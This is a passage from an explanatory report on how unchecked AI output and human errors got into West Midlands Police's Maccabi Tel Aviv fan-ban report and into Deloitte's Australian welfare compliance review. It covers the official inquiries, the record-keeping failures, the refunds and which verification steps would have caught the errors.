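The group gave its original advice eight days before it received the written report, so the report cannot have caused that advice. The group's chair wanted the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" after public criticism. Cooke listened to recordings of the earlier oral briefings and found them largely accurate. However, the false match had been in the silver commander's plan since September, and Cooke assumes that the commanders had the errors in mind when they made their recommendation.

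### Errors that people made without AI

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only the West Ham match to AI.

| Police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham | No such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch police said 1,200 |
| Over 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
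| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

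In February 2026 the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). They had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. They added that some AI material was already in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the group's advice.

The committee did not specify which of the Amsterdam claims came from Copilot, and outsiders cannot inspect the evidence. But at least one error has a human explanation. Guildford told the MPs that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption", so a rule that required checks only on AI output would not have covered it.

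### How the errors passed the force's own checks

The force had a dedicated structure for assessing intelligence and had appointed a specialist commander to run it for this match. Cooke found that some material in the written report had bypassed this structure and that the specialist had no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

Sending the whole report through that structure might not have removed the West Ham match, because the intelligence manager had done the Copilot search. Someone would also have needed to open a primary source, such as West Ham's fixture list, which would have taken a minute or two.

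The force's search of public sources was reasonable, but it was a mistake to use an answer that nobody had confirmed. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the force had first consulted the national football intelligence database, which had no record of Maccabi in Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that Maccabi had played there but nobody had recorded any incidents. One MP asked why the officers had not stopped at that point. The empty result was some evidence that earlier visits had been peaceful, but it could not establish when the last one was. Searching public sources is also normal police practice, as Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara said.

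Most of the Amsterdam errors were even easier to find, because the force already had official Dutch reports that contradicted them. In those reports, the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter, and his attackers apparently belonged to a pro-Palestinian group. A checker who had to quote an exact source passage beside each claim would have noticed that the force's report had reversed the roles.

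The force also spoke only to Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries. Police in those countries could have described how the fans behaved on later trips, whereas more accounts of Amsterdam would have covered the same few days. No one asked the Dutch commanders whether the figure of 5,000 was correct before putting it in the report.

The safety advisory group was the last body that could have caught the errors before the match. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the group's members would not have wanted to second-guess the police, but noted that events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group's chair asked for clearer reasons, which produced more detail, but much of it was wrong.

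### Confirmation bias in choosing sources

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to give it too much weight. All seven errors about Amsterdam exaggerated the disorder or the danger from the fans. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of all seven going this way would be 1 in 128. The true chance is higher, because several of the errors may have shared a cause, and Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies he found. The pattern still suggests more than random carelessness.

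The force's choice of sources supports the same conclusion. It heard from many people who opposed the match but did not consult local Jewish residents until after it had recommended excluding the fans. It had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, but the charity's representative warned that he did not speak for the local community.

The force also relied on its unrecorded conversation with the Dutch police in place of a written source. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had written an account of Amsterdam that mentioned attacks on "a small number of taxis". Roberts said he had not used it in the risk assessment because the conversation had superseded the relevant part. He had tried to discuss the account with Mann, but their meetings fell through. It is usually sound to prefer people who were there, but in this case it meant relying on a conversation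 that nobody else could examine.

Roberts also told MPs that there was "clearly corroboration" for the force's account, since everyone agreed that someone had torn down a Palestinian flag and that there had been a disturbance around a taxi. Those facts are poor evidence for the police report's much stronger claim that 500 to 600 people were tearing down flags.

Bias does not explain everything. O'Hara said the force had found the West Ham match while it was still planning to admit Maccabi's fans, so nobody was looking for a reason to exclude them, and the dates support him. Bias may have made officers less inclined to question the claims about Amsterdam, but the false match could have gone uncorrected because nobody thought it worth checking.

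The committee agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias, but its conclusion was only partly independent of his. The MPs used his findings as well as their own evidence from Amsterdam's police and recordings of the group's meetings.

### What the force failed to record

Nobody recorded or minuted the call with the Dutch police, which Guildford agreed had been the "tipping point". The chief inspector who made it told MPs that it was a conversation between trusted colleagues and that he had wanted candour. He took notes by hand and briefed the silver commander the same day. Eight days later he typed the notes into an email and disposed of the originals.

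By then, the group had met once and its chair had asked the force for clearer reasons. Nobody can now compare the email with the notes, though the delay does not show that the chief inspector changed anything, and Cooke found no evidence of malign intent by any officer.

The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned the figure of 5,000 officers, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford said the silver commander had estimated the number of officers needed in Amsterdam over several days. Notes from the call might have shown whether someone had confused the two cities.

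Guildford also suggested that politicians had pressured the Dutch police to change their account. The committee found broadly the same account as the police gave in a letter from Amsterdam's mayor in November 2024 and a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate in May 2025. Both were written before the dispute in Birmingham, so they cannot have resulted from pressure over it. The mayor wrote partly on behalf of the city's police chief, so the inspectorate's report is the better corroboration.

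For several key documents, Cooke also received no evidence that officers had made notes at the time. They had written their records much later.

Poor records also help explain why the chief constable denied that the force had used AI. On 1 December he attributed the West Ham match to "social media scraping", and on 6 January to a Google search. He learned of the Copilot search three days later, 18 weeks after it took place, and apologised to the committee. The MPs concluded that he had not deliberately misled them, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and people within the force had disclosed it by 6 January, but nobody had told him. According to The Jewish Chronicle, an ethics panel had questioned the force about AI weeks before the false match entered the report.

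If the police had kept a source record with "Copilot, 5 September" beside the sentence about West Ham, Guildford could have seen where the sentence came from before his first appearance. The entry might also have prompted an officer to check whether the match took place.

Birmingham City Council had much better records because it recorded the group's meetings. At the January hearing, an MP quoted the minutes of 7 October as if the police had wanted to exclude Maccabi's fans "in the absence of intelligence". Guildford replied in his letter that the phrase referred to Aston Villa's own fans, about whom the silver commander had no concerns. It would have been hard to tell from the minutes alone which reading was right.

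### What the inquiries led to

On 14 January 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had no confidence in Guildford (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). He retired that month. The committee's later recommendations did not mention AI. It recommended that the force prioritise transparency and attention to detail, and that the government consider how far safety advisory groups should challenge the evidence they receive.

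In its response, which the Home Affairs Committee published in April, the government accepted the recommendations only in part. It promised new guidance for the groups but declined for the time being to create a formal way to refer controversial cases upwards. A month later, Crabb (2026) set out the planned changes in *Safety Advisory Groups*. They cover the role of chairs, conflicts of interest, training and an escalation process, and are due to be published in September 2026. Stronger chairs might ask harder questions, but Crabb's list has no separate item on checking or sourcing evidence. The inspectorate's final report, published in September, called for a wider review of public safety at events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

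The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is still investigating five people. In August 2026 it announced that it had notified Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member of the investigation. It saw an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating the other two officers for potential misconduct.

The allegations are as follows:

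- Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report.
- The senior officer, who led the work on it, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate and may have mishandled sensitive intelligence.
- The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.
- One of the other officers allegedly oversaw the operation without enough diligence and showed a lack of impartiality towards Maccabi's fans.
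- The remaining officer faces questions about oversight of the report and balance in references to the fans.

The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer, and stresses that the notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. In its announcement, it also says that the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision" to exclude the fans. That can be true only of the later reconsideration, since the original advice came before the report.

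### False references in a Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments if they do not meet their obligations. The department wanted to know whether the system behind it worked as intended. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

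Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed false references in the consultancy report and alerted the media. On 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date, a journalist sent the department a list of errors. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible, forwarded the list to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*).

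The list included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. The false references looked plausible because she had published blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. An article attributed to another author did not seem to exist either.

A reference to Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, was harder to judge. He had written an article in the cited issue of the journal, but under a different title. According to the journalist's email, the report used the article to justify principles for designing the system, whereas Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A checker could have corrected the title without reading the article, but would have had to read it to notice this mismatch. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

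### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

With the department's prior agreement, Deloitte had used specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Its staff had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. On 2 September the firm told a different department, the Department of Finance, that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

The firm also wrote that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Rishniw disputed this in her letter of 8 September, writing that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never told her department that AI was responsible. She asked the firm to correct its statement in writing and noted its admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

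Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte did so and that the contract was worth about A$440,000, which makes the repayment roughly 22 per cent of the total. In a letter of apology to the department in October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In the letter, Deloitte does not identify the processes or explain why staff had skipped them.

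### What the corrected version changed

Deloitte sent the department a new version on 26 September, after what it called a comprehensive independent review under its own chief risk officer. The department published it on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) counted more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. Deloitte had also rewritten the reference list and revised its summary of the court case.

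A new passage disclosed the use of AI, but only for the technical work the department had approved. Deloitte's covering letter, released with Rishniw's correspondence, did not mention AI in connection with the citations or the court case, where the errors were. A reader of that letter could easily conclude that AI had caused no problems.

Deloitte maintained that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for findings based on tests of the computer system, which do not depend on a law book. It is less convincing where the report had used a false or misread source to justify a principle. Deleting the reference left the principle unsupported, unless it had needed no support, in which case the reference was unnecessary. A source record would have shown readers which conclusions relied on the deleted material.

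The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, records another update to the corrected version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but does not list the corrections.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

The two organisations left very different records.

| Question | West Midlands Police | Deloitte |
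|---|---|---|
| Could a reader test the claims? | Not until someone leaked the report | Yes, from the published footnotes |
| How did AI content get in? | Dated steps for the West Ham match; unclear for Amsterdam | The two tasks are known, but not who did them or when |
| What did the source say? | Dutch official reports survive; notes of the call do not | Real articles and the court judgment are available |
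| Who had checked the report? | The intelligence specialist had no part in it | The firm admits that staff did not follow its review processes |
| What changed afterwards? | An inspector listed errors beside the evidence | Readers can compare the published versions |

Rudge could find Deloitte's errors because the report was public and its references were specific enough to be proved wrong. In Birmingham, few people could read the written report because it contained sensitive intelligence. *The Sunday Times* obtained a copy and asked the Dutch police about it, more than two weeks after the match. Better footnotes alone would not have let an outsider find the errors in the Birmingham report sooner, so a confidential report needs an independent check by someone with access to it.

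Once the errors were known, the police case was easier to reconstruct than the Deloitte case. Emails and a plan made it possible to trace the West Ham match from the search to the report. Deloitte named the tasks for which it had used AI, but the released letters contain no prompts, drafts or names of reviewers. This difference may be due more to investigative powers than to record-keeping. Cooke's inspectors interviewed 20 people and received about 200 documents, whereas the department's released file is nine pages long.

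### Which step would have caught the errors

Opening a primary source would have shown that the West Ham match was invented, and searching a library catalogue would have raised doubts about the invented books. At a guess, looking up a reference takes five minutes, so a checker could look up 100 in just over eight hours. Reading them closely enough to find the problem with Carney's article would take much longer, so a firm would have to limit close reading to the references its conclusions depend on.

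Telling the recipient that AI had been used would not by itself have corrected any errors. It could have drawn attention to the riskiest sentences, although in Birmingham the human errors would have remained. A second signature would have added little unless the second person had checked the sources.

Another written rule might not have helped. West Midlands Police already had a structure for validating intelligence, and Deloitte already had review processes and a policy on disclosing AI, but staff bypassed or ignored them. A safeguard against this would have to block the report's release until the check is complete. For example, the safety advisory group could refuse any claim without a source passage beside it.

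### What two cases cannot show

As with wrongful arrests and false citations, these cases are known only because someone made the failure public, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate for police briefings or consultancy reports. AI errors may also be overrepresented among reported failures, because a nonexistent football match makes a better news story than an inflated estimate of police numbers.

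The cases also cannot show what accurate reports would have changed. West Midlands Police had reliable intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against Maccabi's fans, and the advisory group first gave its advice after briefings that were mostly accurate, so it might have reached the same view with an accurate report. Deloitte's recommendations might also have been the same with correct footnotes.

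Investigators who know that a report was wrong can also see warning signs that would have seemed normal at the time. To find out whether checking was unusually poor in Birmingham, someone would have to examine briefings that caused no scandal. Cooke planned fieldwork in six other police forces. This could provide a comparison if the inspectors traced claims to their sources, as they did for the Maccabi match.
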